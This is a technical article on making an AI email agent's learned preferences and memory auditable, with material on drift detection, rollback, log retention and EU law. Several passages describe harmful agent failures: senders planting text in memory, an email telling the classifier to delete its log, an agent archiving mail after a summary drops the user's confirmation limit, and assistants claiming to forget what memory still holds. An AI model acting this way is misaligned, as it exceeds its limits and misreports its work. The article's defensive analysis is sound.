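Dabas and colleagues first added an instruction to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 for neutral memories.

They also used a small language model to filter out irrelevant memories before the main model received them. The filter removed every misleading memory in MemDrift, where private life and work are completely separate. It did worse on 50 cases with less obvious connections. For example, a memory that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is relevant to planning a meal, because it implies that they are vegetarian. Across the 50 cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let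 through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

Maya's notes would be hard to filter this way because many of them concern email and seem at least slightly relevant to any message. It would be more reliable to store a scope with each note, such as a sender or a category, and have the program select notes by scope. A note about her home would then never reach the model that files her mail. However, the program would miss useful connections that nobody had written into the scope.

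### Old notes survive and current ones go missing

In January, Maya tells her agent to keep the billing platform's offers because she is thinking of changing her plan. In March she chooses a plan and tells the agent to archive the offers. If the agent adds a second note without marking the first as outdated, a search may retrieve either note or both. Ding and colleagues warn that a months-old summary can override newer evidence simply because it matches the search better.

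Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, tested how well agents keep up with changing preferences. They invented 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appeared, changed or lapsed between tasks. The agents had to work out the current preferences from conversations and activity logs, which also contained irrelevant and misleading entries. They then had to order deliveries, arrange purchases in shops and restaurants, or book travel, with four attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results with the full history:

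| What the agent could use | Average success rate | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 50% | 34% |
| A memory it maintained itself | 45% | 26% |
| A search over stored records | 43% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues report that 14 of the 27 model configurations did better with a memory that the agent maintained itself than with the full history, but the six strongest did worse. These results are more mixed than their statement that most models did worse when they relied on memory. A possible explanation is that notes help a weaker model cope with a long history, while a stronger model loses details it could have used.

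Success rates generally fell as a user's history grew, whether or not the agent had a memory. The researchers think the memories made this worse because they lost information and accumulated errors with each update. These rates combine several kinds of failure, including mistakes in using the tools, so they don't measure how often an agent followed an outdated preference.

Better storage would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the agents the correct preferences for each task, DeepSeek and Claude models still succeeded only 53% and 51% of the time. Preferences that depend on missing information were even harder to follow. The Claude models averaged 27% on tasks where the agent first had to ask a question or look something up, compared with 46% on ordinary tasks. Maya's wish to read offers only before her renewal is one such preference, because the agent has to find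 out the renewal date.

One proposed remedy is to let old notes fade. Lam and colleagues adopt a formula that gives each note a weight based on the time *t* since the agent last retrieved it:

weight = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ)

Here η sets how fast notes fade and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η = 90 days and κ = 1, a note last retrieved a week ago has a weight of 0.93, and one last retrieved a year ago has a weight of 0.02. The agent ignores notes whose weight is below a chosen threshold.

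This could work badly for email. Maya's accountant sends one important tax notice a year, so the note about it would fade before the next one arrived. An outdated note about weekly promotions would stay, because the agent would retrieve it for each new promotion. It would be safer to mark an outdated note as superseded and link it to its replacement, as HabitusMem's status field allows.

When the search fails to retrieve a note, the failure is hard to notice afterwards because the decision record lists only the notes that went into the prompt. If the record also lists the best matches that the search left out, with their scores, a developer can tell whether the right note didn't exist or scored slightly too low to be included.

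### An instruction disappears when the agent condenses its context

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job an agent may replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Suppose Maya asks the agent to go through 3,000 old messages and adds, "Suggest what to archive, but don't archive anything until I confirm." After several hundred messages, the agent summarizes the conversation as "The user is clearing out her inbox and wants old promotions archived" and starts archiving. Her preference memory could be accurate and still not prevent this, because the instruction was only in the conversation.

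Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can lose the exact detail a later action needs and still do well on tests of overall recall. A summary that kept 49 of 50 facts would score 98%, even if the missing fact was that the agent needed Maya's permission.

HabitusMem's experiments give some idea of how much a summary can lose. On the multiple-choice questions, the Qwen model's accuracy was 56.9% with the full history and 48.4% with a summary written by a language model. On the shopping and travel tasks, which Lu and colleagues took from VitaBench 2.0, the results were:

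| Qwen model's results | Full history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Success in at least one of four attempts | 59% | 61% |
| Success in all four attempts | 13% | 7% |

The model could still complete about as many tasks at least once, but less consistently. Lu and colleagues think this is because the model, given the summary, had to work out the user's choice again on every attempt. With a DeepSeek model, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts fell less, from 11% to 9%. These summaries covered past behaviour, not instructions for the current job, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would forget a limit that Maya had set.

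Because a summary can omit something, a limit on what the agent may do should not depend on text alone. If Maya asks to confirm each step, the program can block the archive action until she confirms it, even if a summary omits her request. The program can also add her current instructions to the prompt word for word after each summary. The audit trail should store each summary and when the agent wrote it, so that a developer can check whether the instruction was still in the prompt when a message disappeared.

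### A sender's words become the user's preference

An email agent constantly reads text that its user didn't write. Suppose a newsletter sent to a user named Maya ends with "Add us to your contacts so you never miss an issue", and the agent stores the note "Maya never wants to miss an issue of this newsletter." The note looks like something Maya said, but it came from the sender's promotion.

A sender could also deliberately try to influence the agent's memory. Ding and colleagues warn that a harmful entry can take effect long after the conversation that created it. Checking new messages for suspicious text won't help by then, because the entry is already in memory. A single sentence could affect every message the agent applies it to. Their survey and the paper by Lam and colleagues describe this risk for agents in general, but it is reasonable to expect it in email because anyone can send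 a message.

The remedy is to record who said what. The program knows whether a piece of text came from Maya's chat with the agent or from an incoming message, so it can attach this information before the model reads the text. Each note should then include:

- whose words it is based on: Maya's, a sender's or the agent's own inference
- the instruction, correction or message it came from
- whether Maya has confirmed it

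A sender's words can help the agent understand a message, but they shouldn't create a preference unless Maya confirms it. If Maya forwards a client's request and writes "please do this", she is asking the agent to carry out that one request as the client described it. Her approval doesn't make the rest of the client's message a standing preference.

Lam and colleagues propose a cryptographic signature to confirm that a note comes from a trusted source. This would help detect notes that another program had inserted, but not the newsletter mistake, because the trusted agent wrote that note itself and would have signed it.

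When the agent rewrites its notes, it also has to keep the record of who said what. If it merges one of Maya's instructions with a claim from a newsletter, the new note should list both origins, and the agent should treat it as unconfirmed until Maya approves it. If the note lists only Maya, a developer who later investigates a misfiled message will conclude that Maya asked for it to be filed that way.

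## Detect a change in behaviour, announce it and undo it

When Maya's classifier adopts a new rule or her agent rewrites a note, some of her mail starts going somewhere else, and she may not find out for weeks. The system can shorten that time by handling every change in the same order. It saves the old version, tests the new one on stored mail, monitors how it performs, tells Maya what changed and keeps a way to undo it.

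### Keep every version in one history

The version history lists each change with its cause. Here is part of Maya's, starting with rule 14:

| Date | Change | Cause | Versions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | New rule 14: archive everything from the billing platform | Decisions 7702, 7951 and 8160 | Preference set 41, model 3, prompt 12 |
| 28 September 2026 | Rule 15 replaces rule 14: archive mail from the platform unless the subject contains "payment" | Maya's edit, after she found decision 8214 | Preference set 42, model 3, prompt 12 |
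| 19 January 2027 | New model | Provider's update | Preference set 42, model 4, prompt 12 |
| 2 February 2027 | New definition of "promotions" in the prompt | Developer's edit | Preference set 42, model 4, prompt 13 |

Model and prompt changes belong in the same history as preference changes because they can alter what a preference does while its text stays the same. "Archive promotions from this sender" covers more mail if model 4 labels more of the sender's mail "promotions" than model 3 did. Suppose Maya's overrides rise in late January. A developer who had only the preference changes would find none after September and might conclude that Maya had changed her mind.

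New entries in the history should never overwrite earlier ones. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that never edits a saved version. A movable tag marks the version in force, and ordinary searches skip the others. To go back to an earlier version, the system moves the tag and records the move as a new entry in the history.

A trained filter may change after every message, so saving each version of its weights would be wasteful. A nightly copy is enough if the system also keeps the updates it has made since then.

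### Replay stored mail before the change takes effect

Suppose the classifier proposes a new rule that archives promotions from all of Maya's suppliers. Before activating it, the program tests it on her last 1,000 messages, about two weeks of mail. The rule would change 37 decisions. Maya had archived 30 of those messages unread, so the rule would have done what she wanted with them. She had opened or answered the other seven: three announcements of price increases, two invoices with an advertisement at the top and two invitations to a course she had paid for.

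The program should show her those seven messages first. The rule is right for about 81% of the messages it affects, but it saves her only the perhaps two minutes it takes to archive 30 promotions by hand. At 10 minutes for each misfiled message, the seven mistakes would take her 70 minutes.

Maya adds exceptions for prices, invoices and bookings, and a second replay on the same mail shows no mistakes. That result is weak evidence, because she wrote the exceptions to fit those seven messages. Her exception for the word "payment" also fitted all 13 notices the program had on file. The second replay should use different mail, such as the previous month's. It should also include every message that an earlier version got wrong, so that a new rule can't bring back an old fault unnoticed.

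An agent's memory can go through a similar test. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that can try out a preference on three tasks before activating it. The preference should help with the first task, do no harm on the second, where it shouldn't apply, and have no effect on the third, which comes from an unrelated field. The system activates the preference if at least 60% of the trials succeed, including one where it should help. With three trials, two successes are enough, so a preference can affect unrelated tasks and still pass. One failure of that kind should be enough to block a preference that hides mail.

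### What replay misses

Replay can test a rule only on mail that has already arrived. If a kind of message makes up one in 1,000 of Maya's emails, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Two weeks of mail will usually not include her accountant's yearly tax notice, and a sample taken before the billing platform wrote its new templates could not include them.

Random variation causes the opposite problem by adding differences unrelated to the change. If the language model labels 1% of messages differently each time it runs, replaying 1,000 messages would change about 10 labels even if the rules stayed the same. When only a rule has changed, the program can avoid this by reusing the stored labels and rerunning just the rules. When the model or the prompt has changed, the program has to run the model again. It can first run the old version twice to estimate how many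 differences arise by chance, then repeat the run several times for each message that the old and new versions treat differently.

A replay also leaves out Maya's reactions. If the new rule had been in force two weeks ago, she might have corrected it on the second day, and the classifier would have learned from that. The trial period, in which the classifier only records what it would have archived, partly solves this problem because it uses new mail and lets her respond.

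### Watch each preference after it takes effect

For each preference, the system should keep the number of times it has settled a decision, how many of those decisions Maya reversed, and the date she last confirmed it. A sudden rise in the override rate is the simplest alarm. Suppose she normally reverses 2% of a preference's decisions. The chance of three or more reversals in ten uses is then

1 − (0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ + 45 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸) ≈ 0.0009

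or about 0.09%. Three reversals in ten are therefore a good reason to suspend the preference and ask her about it. The table shows how often this alarm would go off at other override rates.

| True override rate | Chance of an alarm in ten uses |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 95% |

Fifty preferences, each used ten times a week, would produce about two false alarms a year. But a modest rise to 10% could go unnoticed for months, so a second check over a longer window, such as the last 100 uses, is useful.

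The ten uses have to be ones that Maya saw. If she opens one archived message in 50, a rule that is wrong 30% of the time has an apparent override rate of 0.6%, and the alarm will almost never go off. Counting only the messages she saw fixes the rate, but it then takes 500 uses to get ten that she saw. Preferences that hide mail therefore depend on random audits, or on the program deliberately leaving a few of their messages in the inbox.

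TEPA has a similar alarm. It counts how often new evidence supports a stored preference (*s*) and how often it conflicts with it (*f*), and withdraws the preference if (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2) falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own, this rule would be very slow to withdraw an old preference. One with 98 supporting observations would be withdrawn only after 231 conflicts. TEPA therefore also withdraws a preference when its recent success rate falls below 0.34, so two conflicts in three recent observations are enough.

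Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which the right choice suddenly reversed. After the reversal, a memory that kept every old entry active succeeded 21% of the time, worse than having no memory (31%). TEPA succeeded 95% of the time. The simulation labelled each piece of evidence with the preference it concerned. An email agent would have to infer which preference was involved from Maya's behaviour, so it would probably do less well.

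A user's wishes can also change without any overrides. Maya may start opening the platform's offers in her archive because she is thinking of changing her plan, but never move one back. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) compares a short-term average of the user's behaviour with a slower long-term one, and treats a large gap as a sign of change. The method was designed for the tone and length of a chatbot's replies, but it suits this case too. Suppose Maya used to open one offer in 20, then ignored one and opened the next four. Her average over those five offers is 0.80, while a long-term average that gives each new offer a weight of 0.1 has risen only from 0.05 to 0.37. The gap is a reason to ask her, since five offers are too few to change a preference without her agreement.

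### How a standard drift detector works

Override alarms cover one preference at a time. To watch the classifier as a whole, a developer can use a general drift detector. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, is one of the simplest and works with any learning algorithm. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, describe these steps:

1. After each decision, find out whether it was right, and calculate the error rate so far, *p*, and its standard deviation, *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of decisions.
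2. Keep the values of *p* and *s* from the point where their sum was lowest. These are *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ.
3. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ, give a warning and start saving examples.
4. If it reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ, declare drift and train a new model on the examples saved since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose Maya's classifier has archived 400 messages, 20 of them wrongly, and this is its best point so far. Then *p*ₘᵢₙ is 0.050 and *s*ₘᵢₙ is 0.011, so the warning level is 0.072 and the drift level is 0.083. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the warning comes after about 30 more messages and the drift alarm after about 65. The roughly 35 messages in between are too few to train a new model, so for one person's mail the method is more useful as an alarm.

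Gama and colleagues tested DDM on Australian electricity prices, with a model that predicted whether the price would rise or fall. A model trained on all the past data was wrong 18.7% of the time on the final day. With DDM choosing the training period, the error rate was 10.4%, as low as with the best period they could find in hindsight.

DDM becomes less sensitive over time because it averages all the errors since the last drift, as *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) points out. Incomplete feedback slows detection far more. The table shows the average detection delay when the error rate jumps from 5% to 20%.

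| Messages archived before the jump | Mistakes that Maya finds | Messages until the alarm | Wrongly archived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | All | 65 | 13 |
| 4,000 | All | 190 | 38 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 50 | 1,780 | 356 |

At 400 archived messages a week, the last alarm takes more than four weeks, and it depends on Maya happening to find about seven mistakes. If she had grown more trusting and opened only one archived message in 200, the rate of mistakes she finds would stay at 0.1%, so DDM would have no change to detect and might never raise the alarm.

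Another common detector, ADWIN, avoids the problem of a long history by averaging over a window that grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks when ADWIN detects a change (*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, 2026). But like DDM, it needs prompt feedback. In *What Changed?* (2026), a detector that normally took 1,300 examples to detect a change took 2,300 when the correct labels arrived 1,000 examples late. So if Maya finds mistakes two weeks after they happen, the alarm will be about two weeks late too.

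Continuous learning can also hide a classifier's drift. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) tested drift detectors on models that adapt continuously and found that routine small updates absorbed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors before the detector could use it. This is harmless if the classifier has adapted to what the user wants, but the low error rate is misleading if it has adapted to one-sided feedback. A developer can run a frozen copy of the classifier alongside the live one, so that a change in the mail or the user still shows up as a rise in the frozen copy's errors.

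Without feedback, a detector can find only changes in the incoming mail (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, 2026), not changes in what Maya wants. It could still detect that a rule has begun to catch messages with a different label.

### Decide which changes to announce

An alarm tells the system that something may be wrong. A notice lets Maya judge for herself, but too many notices would waste the time that the classifier is meant to save. Suppose the classifier makes 40 changes to its preferences in a month, of which four change what happens to any of her stored mail. If she needs 15 seconds to read a notice and a minute to read a weekly digest, the options compare like this:

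| Policy | Messages a month | Reading time a month | Average wait before she hears of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice for every change | 40 | 10 minutes | None |
| A weekly digest | 4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 days |
| A notice only when an action changes | 4 | 1 minute | None |

The last policy looks best, but the program relies on replay to tell which changes matter, and replay misses new kinds of mail. A sensible combination is to send an immediate notice when a change starts to hide or delete messages, and to list other changes in a digest.

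These times depend on Maya reading the notices she gets. Related evidence suggests that many people wouldn't. Nearly half the respondents in the Virus Bulletin poll didn't regularly check their spam folder, and Priority Inbox showed its explanations only to people who hovered over a marker. The log should record whether Maya opened each notice, and the classifier shouldn't count an unopened one as approval. If she hasn't opened the notice about a preference that hides mail, the preference can stay in its trial period.

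A useful notice names the change, shows one or two affected messages and has an undo button. For example, it might read, "New rule: archive promotions from your billing platform. It would have archived 3 messages last month, including 'Save 20% on an annual plan'." Memory software may already store the data needed for this. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that the open-source memory layer mem0 keeps a history of each memory, including the old text of deleted ones. An assistant built on mem0 could show Maya the old and new wording side by side.

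Ordinary code should write the notice from the change that took effect, because a chatbot's reply that it has forgotten something is poor evidence that it has. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something. The assistant in the scripted conversations confirmed every request, but no memory system fully met more than 1.5% of them, or about two of the 135. Some kept information that simple questions could still retrieve, while others deleted far more than the user had asked.

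### Undo the rule, the learning and the filing

If Maya presses "undo", the system may have to reverse several things. Deleting a rule, or rebuilding the weights without a bad update, affects only future mail and doesn't move messages the classifier has already archived.

Few agent systems can do any of this. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. They distinguish between reverting what the agent has stored, reversing a half-finished job and undoing effects outside the agent, which they consider the rarest. In email, such effects would include sent replies and permanently deleted messages. The agent should ask before taking these actions, because no version history can reverse them.

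Archived messages are easier to recover. To re-file them, the program can go through these steps:

1. Find every decision record in which the faulty rule set the action.
2. Leave out messages that Maya has since moved, answered or deleted.
3. Run the corrected version on the rest, and select the messages it would have left in the inbox.
4. Show them to her in a separate list. If the program simply returned a five-month-old message to the inbox, it would appear in date order, hundreds of messages down.
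5. Record each move as the program's own, so that the classifier doesn't count it as a correction by Maya.

If the classifier also trained on the rule's decisions, the developer should retrain it without them.

### A deleted note can survive in a summary

Notes are harder to undo than rules because an agent writes new notes from old ones. Suppose the agent writes "Maya archives mail from her billing platform", uses that note in a monthly summary, and later uses the summary in a profile of her. Deleting the first note leaves the other two in place, and either could cause the agent to archive her next payment notice.

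Ameur and colleagues measured how often this kind of copying happens. They added 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, to long conversations and had a language model write memories from them. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets and searched everything that remained. Even when encryption had made the original messages unreadable, they recovered 67 of the 71 secrets from the model's notes and summaries. Summaries can also contain preferences, although the study tested only secrets.

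To find every copy, the system needs a record of which texts each note came from. When the researchers linked each note only to the most similar earlier texts, they could still recover the topic of 13 secrets. They recovered none when they treated everything in the model's prompt as a possible source of the new note and erased every note that depended on a forgotten message.

The safer method deletes a lot. If a note draws on *f* messages and the user withdraws a share *p* of all messages at random, the chance that the note survives is about

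(1 − *p*)ᶠ

With *p* = 1%, a note based on four messages survives 96% of the time, and one based on 100 messages 37% of the time. In the experiment, withdrawing 1% of the messages erased 73% of the notes when the model summarised whole conversations, but only 3.8% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time. The agent can then rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages. With whole-conversation summaries, a score for answering questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and rose back to 27.9 once the notes were rewritten. An email agent that writes each note from a few corrections will therefore be much easier to repair than one that regularly summarises everything it has stored.

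Even this may not be enough, because the agent can learn the same thing again. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted the messages that stated a fact and everything derived from them. A model given the remaining related records could still work out the fact in 85% to 99% of cases. In Maya's case, the three archived promotions would still be in her correction records, so the agent could write the same note the next time it reviews them.

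Marking a mistaken note as retracted is therefore better than deleting it. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which an agent used a retracted record to recognise three rewordings of a preference that the user had withdrawn. It couldn't have recognised them if it had deleted the record. But retracted notes shouldn't go into the prompt that sorts Maya's mail, because *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory can influence an agent's answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. The program can instead compare each proposed note with the retracted ones and ask Maya before it accepts a match. If she asks to erase a note for privacy, the program has to delete the retracted copy too.

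### Maya's rule, caught and reversed

On 1 March 2027, rule 15 archives the billing platform's final notice about invoice 2291 because the subject lacks the word "payment". The rule has archived 33 messages since September without an override, so neither the override alarm nor DDM gives any warning.

That night, the program compares the labels of the messages each rule has archived. All 33 earlier ones were labelled "promotions", but the model has labelled this one "payments" with a probability of 0.93. The next morning, Maya gets a notice with the message's subject line and a question about whether the rule should have archived it. She answers no, and the program suspends the rule and returns the message to the top of her inbox.

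The program then proposes a replacement rule that depends on the label, "archive promotions from the billing platform", and replays all the platform's mail since September. The new rule would have archived the same 33 promotions and left every payment notice in the inbox, including the one from the day before. Maya confirms the rule, and it becomes part of preference set 43. The program searches for other messages to re-file and finds one more, a receipt that arrived the same afternoon with the subject "Thanks, we've charged your card".

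In September, Maya took two weeks to find a missed notice, but this time it took one night and about two minutes of her attention. The precautions take her nine minutes a month if she spends one on the notices, four on the digests and four on the replays of new rules. That is slightly less than the 10 minutes she loses to one misfiled message. The yearly total of 108 minutes is worthwhile if the precautions prevent one missed payment that would have taken two hours to sort out.

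## Decide how long to keep the log and who may read it

Before it replaced rule 15, the program replayed the mail that the billing platform had sent Maya since September. This worked because the messages were still in her archive. If she had deleted them, the program would have needed copies from the log.

Those copies help developers investigate faults, but they also expose private mail to anyone who steals the log. Suppose a client emails Maya about an illness and later asks her to delete the message. If the log holds the first 1,500 characters, that text remains after she deletes the email from her mailbox.

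Many investigations don't need the text, though. Maya needed only the source field and the rule number to trace her failed-payment notice to rule 14. She would have needed the text only if the model had mislabelled the notice. It therefore makes sense to keep the text for a much shorter time than the rest of the record.

### Four ways to store a message

| Stored form | What an investigator can do | What an investigator can't do | What a thief could learn |
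|---|---|---|---|
| Full model input | Rerun the decision, remove a suspected cause, test a new model | See parts of the message that the model never received | Everything the model received |
| Redacted text | Read what the message was about and rerun it approximately | Reproduce a decision that depended on the removed details | Anything the redaction missed |
| Extracted features | Rerun or retrain a model that uses the same features | Rerun a language model or try a new feature | Facts such as who writes to Maya and how often she replies |
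| Hash | Confirm that a surviving copy matches what the model received | Recover the text | Short or predictable texts, by guessing |

Redaction replaces details such as names and account numbers with placeholders. "Card declined for invoice [number]" is still clearly about a payment. Numbered placeholders, such as "[person 1]" and "[person 2]", preserve who said what to whom. To measure how much redaction affects the classifier, the program can classify a sample of messages with and without redaction and compare the labels. If 480 of 500 labels match, a replay on redacted text is a reasonable guide for most mail.

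Mail contains secrets, such as the password in Foyer's trial export, and automatic redaction misses some of them. If 500 of the 26,000 messages Maya receives in a year contain a password or an account number, a program that finds 98% of them leaves ten in the log. Redacted text therefore also needs an expiry date and restricted access.

A hash can also reveal the text it was made from. The billing platform's notices follow a template, so if only a four-digit invoice number varies, a thief can hash all 10,000 possible versions and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. The program should use a different key for each message and store the keys apart from the log. Destroying a message's key then makes its hash useless, even to someone who guesses the text.

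### Keep the text briefly and the decisions longer

The periods below are a proposal for one person's mail, based mainly on how long Maya's faults took to surface.

| What to keep | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full model input, encrypted | 30 days | Maya took two weeks to find the failed-payment notice, which leaves about two more to investigate |
| Redacted text and features | 90 days | This matches the preview period for new rules, and the program can rebuild recent weights from the features |
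| Decision records without text | 13 months | Yearly mail, such as the accountant's tax notice, arrives at least once |
| Corrections and preference history | While the preference is active, then 13 months | Maya may discover a misfiled message long after the rule has gone |
| Messages kept as tests for old faults | As long as Maya agrees, with a yearly review | A new rule could otherwise bring an old fault back |

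At 500 messages a week, 30 days of full text covers about 2,100 messages. When Maya permanently deletes a message, the program should delete the log's copies of it immediately instead of waiting for them to expire.

If the log is kept only briefly and Maya finds out two months after deleting a message that she needed it, nobody can rerun the classifier's decision. A developer who is already investigating a fault can put a hold on the messages involved, but each hold needs an end date, or the log will gradually fill with exceptions.

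Deletion also has to cover the backups. The program can encrypt each day's text with a separate key and destroy that key after 30 days, which makes every backup copy of that day's text unreadable at once.

### Who may read what

Maya should be able to read the whole log of her own mail, ideally by opening a message and asking why the classifier put it where it did. Her correspondents haven't agreed to any logging, and most don't know that it happens. The log can also reveal things about them that their emails don't, such as that Maya ignores most of what one client sends. The provider shouldn't show data about her correspondents to other users or use it to train a model shared across users.

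An employer has a legitimate interest in whether the classifier works, but can usually judge that from aggregate figures, such as error rates and the number of messages without a decision record. Aggregate figures for a very small team can still expose individuals, because when an average covers only two people, each can work out the other's figure. The times when an employee opened and answered messages also show when they were working. An administrator who needs to read the text of a message should have to name the fault under investigation, get a second person's approval and tell the employee.

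The provider's engineers often want real examples of failures. Aberdeen and colleagues report that Google's Priority Inbox team examined only the features and models of their own accounts when debugging. This protects other users, but Google engineers may never receive the kinds of mail that cause trouble for a design studio. A user with a problem could therefore choose to share a single decision record after seeing what it contains, and the engineer's access could expire after a week.

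Whoever reads the log, the system should record the access where Maya can see it.

### When the mail behind a preference disappears

People delete mail for different reasons. If Maya deletes old promotions to save space, she will expect the rule she confirmed to keep working. The program can replace the rule's links to those messages with a short entry, such as "based on three corrections, messages since deleted".

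If she erases a message because it is private, she will expect anything that reveals its contents to go as well. A rule to archive reminders from a fertility clinic shows that she had an appointment there, even after every reminder has gone. What the program should do depends on how it stored the preference:

| Form | After an erasure for privacy |
|---|---|
| Rule | Keep it only if it doesn't reveal the erased message and either Maya confirmed it or the remaining corrections still support it |
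| Word counts in a naive Bayes filter | Subtract the message's words |
| Weights in a logistic regression | Restore a copy from before the message and repeat the later updates without it |
| Stored example | Delete it |
| Written note | Delete it and every note derived from it, then write a new one from the remaining corrections |

The program has to update the word counts before it deletes the last copy of a message, because it needs the text to know which words to subtract. Otherwise the name of a rare disease could stay in the word list with a count of one, which would show that Maya received a message about it. Removing a message's effect from the model's weights is harder. After 90 days the features needed to rebuild the weights will be gone, so the program has to retrain the model from whatever labelled mail is left.

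If an inferred rule loses some of its evidence, the program should treat it as a proposal again and ask Maya. One remaining correction out of three is little reason to keep hiding mail. The audit trail should record that an erasure took place and when, but not what the message contained.

### Make changes to the log visible

A log is poor evidence if someone can change it without being noticed. An append-only log doesn't allow changes to old entries, so corrections are added as new ones. A hash chain makes any change to an old entry detectable, because each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash.

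Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic shows the principle. In this example, the program multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the decision number, adds 1 for "archive" or 2 for "inbox", and keeps the last three digits. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the first action from "archive" to "inbox".

| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash after tampering |
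|---|---|---|---|
| 8214, archive | 31 × 0 + 8214 + 1 = 8215 | 215 | 216 |
| 8215, inbox | 31 × 215 + 8215 + 2 = 14882 | 882 | 913 |
| 8216, archive | 31 × 882 + 8216 + 1 = 35559 | 559 | 520 |

Changing one word changes every later hash. With this toy formula, a forger could easily find a different entry that gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

A forger who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every hash that follows it. The program should send the latest hash to a separate place every night, such as Maya's phone. If her phone holds 559 and the log now gives 520 for that night, someone has altered an earlier entry.

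The chain must also remain verifiable after routine deletion. It should include only a keyed hash of the message text, sender and subject, with the originals stored separately so that erasing them doesn't break the chain. When the first two entries in the example expire, the program can delete them and keep 882 as the starting point for checking the third.

The classifier should have permission only to add entries to the log. It reads email from strangers, and one of those messages could instruct it to delete the record of its actions. A separate program should carry out the scheduled deletions and log each one.

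A hash chain can't show whether an entry was accurate when it was written. If a bug had recorded "trained model" as the source of Maya's archived notice, the chain would have preserved the mistake. The chain can't reveal a decision that the classifier never logged, so an administrator also has to compare the log with the mail server's count. If someone cuts off the newest entries, the rest still form a valid chain, so only the separately stored hash can reveal the loss.

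### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes. Maya's studio is a business, so she can't rely on this exception for its mail, and neither can the company that supplies her classifier.

**Minimisation.** Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose and allows storage in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. The decision record should therefore include only fields that somebody will need. The possibility that a year of full text might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep it. These limits still apply to redacted text if someone can link it to a person using other data.

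**Access.** Under Article 15, people can request a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, which can include preferences it has inferred. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Maya and her clients all have this right. A copy must not harm the rights of others, so one client's copy shouldn't contain another's messages.

**Erasure.** Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including for data the law requires an organisation to keep. Tax law may require Maya to keep a client's invoice, but that doesn't justify keeping a second copy in the classifier's log.

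Under the GDPR, a business can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent, as long as the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh them. Keeping the log briefly and limiting who can read it help justify logging mail from people who never agreed to it.

### When the EU AI Act requires a log

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12 and the introductory text reproduced by Springlex (2024), these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Record keeping*, a guide to the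 Act, describes the same six-month minimum in Article 26 for deployers, the organisations that use such a system.

The 13 months proposed for Maya's decision records would meet that minimum. UiPath's 60-day log would meet it only if the customer exported the entries. The duty is to keep records of events, which doesn't obviously require keeping a copy of every email.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further extension, since the dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public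 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Sorting personal mail is ordinarily outside the high-risk category because it isn't among the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explain that the list is exhaustive and that classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. Misfiling an important payment notice doesn't make a general email classifier high-risk.

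Suppose, however, that Maya's studio advertises for a designer, receives 200 applications by email and buys a classifier designed to handle them. The draft's examples suggest the following results, including for some other uses in a business inbox:

| Intended use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| File all applications in one folder | Exempt |
| Organise CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Acknowledge applications and schedule interviews | Exempt |
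| Score or rank applicants | High-risk |
| Archive applications that look unsuitable | High-risk |
| Assign client requests to staff by availability | Outside the listed uses |
| Assign client requests by past response times | High-risk |
| Rate employees on how quickly they answer clients | High-risk |

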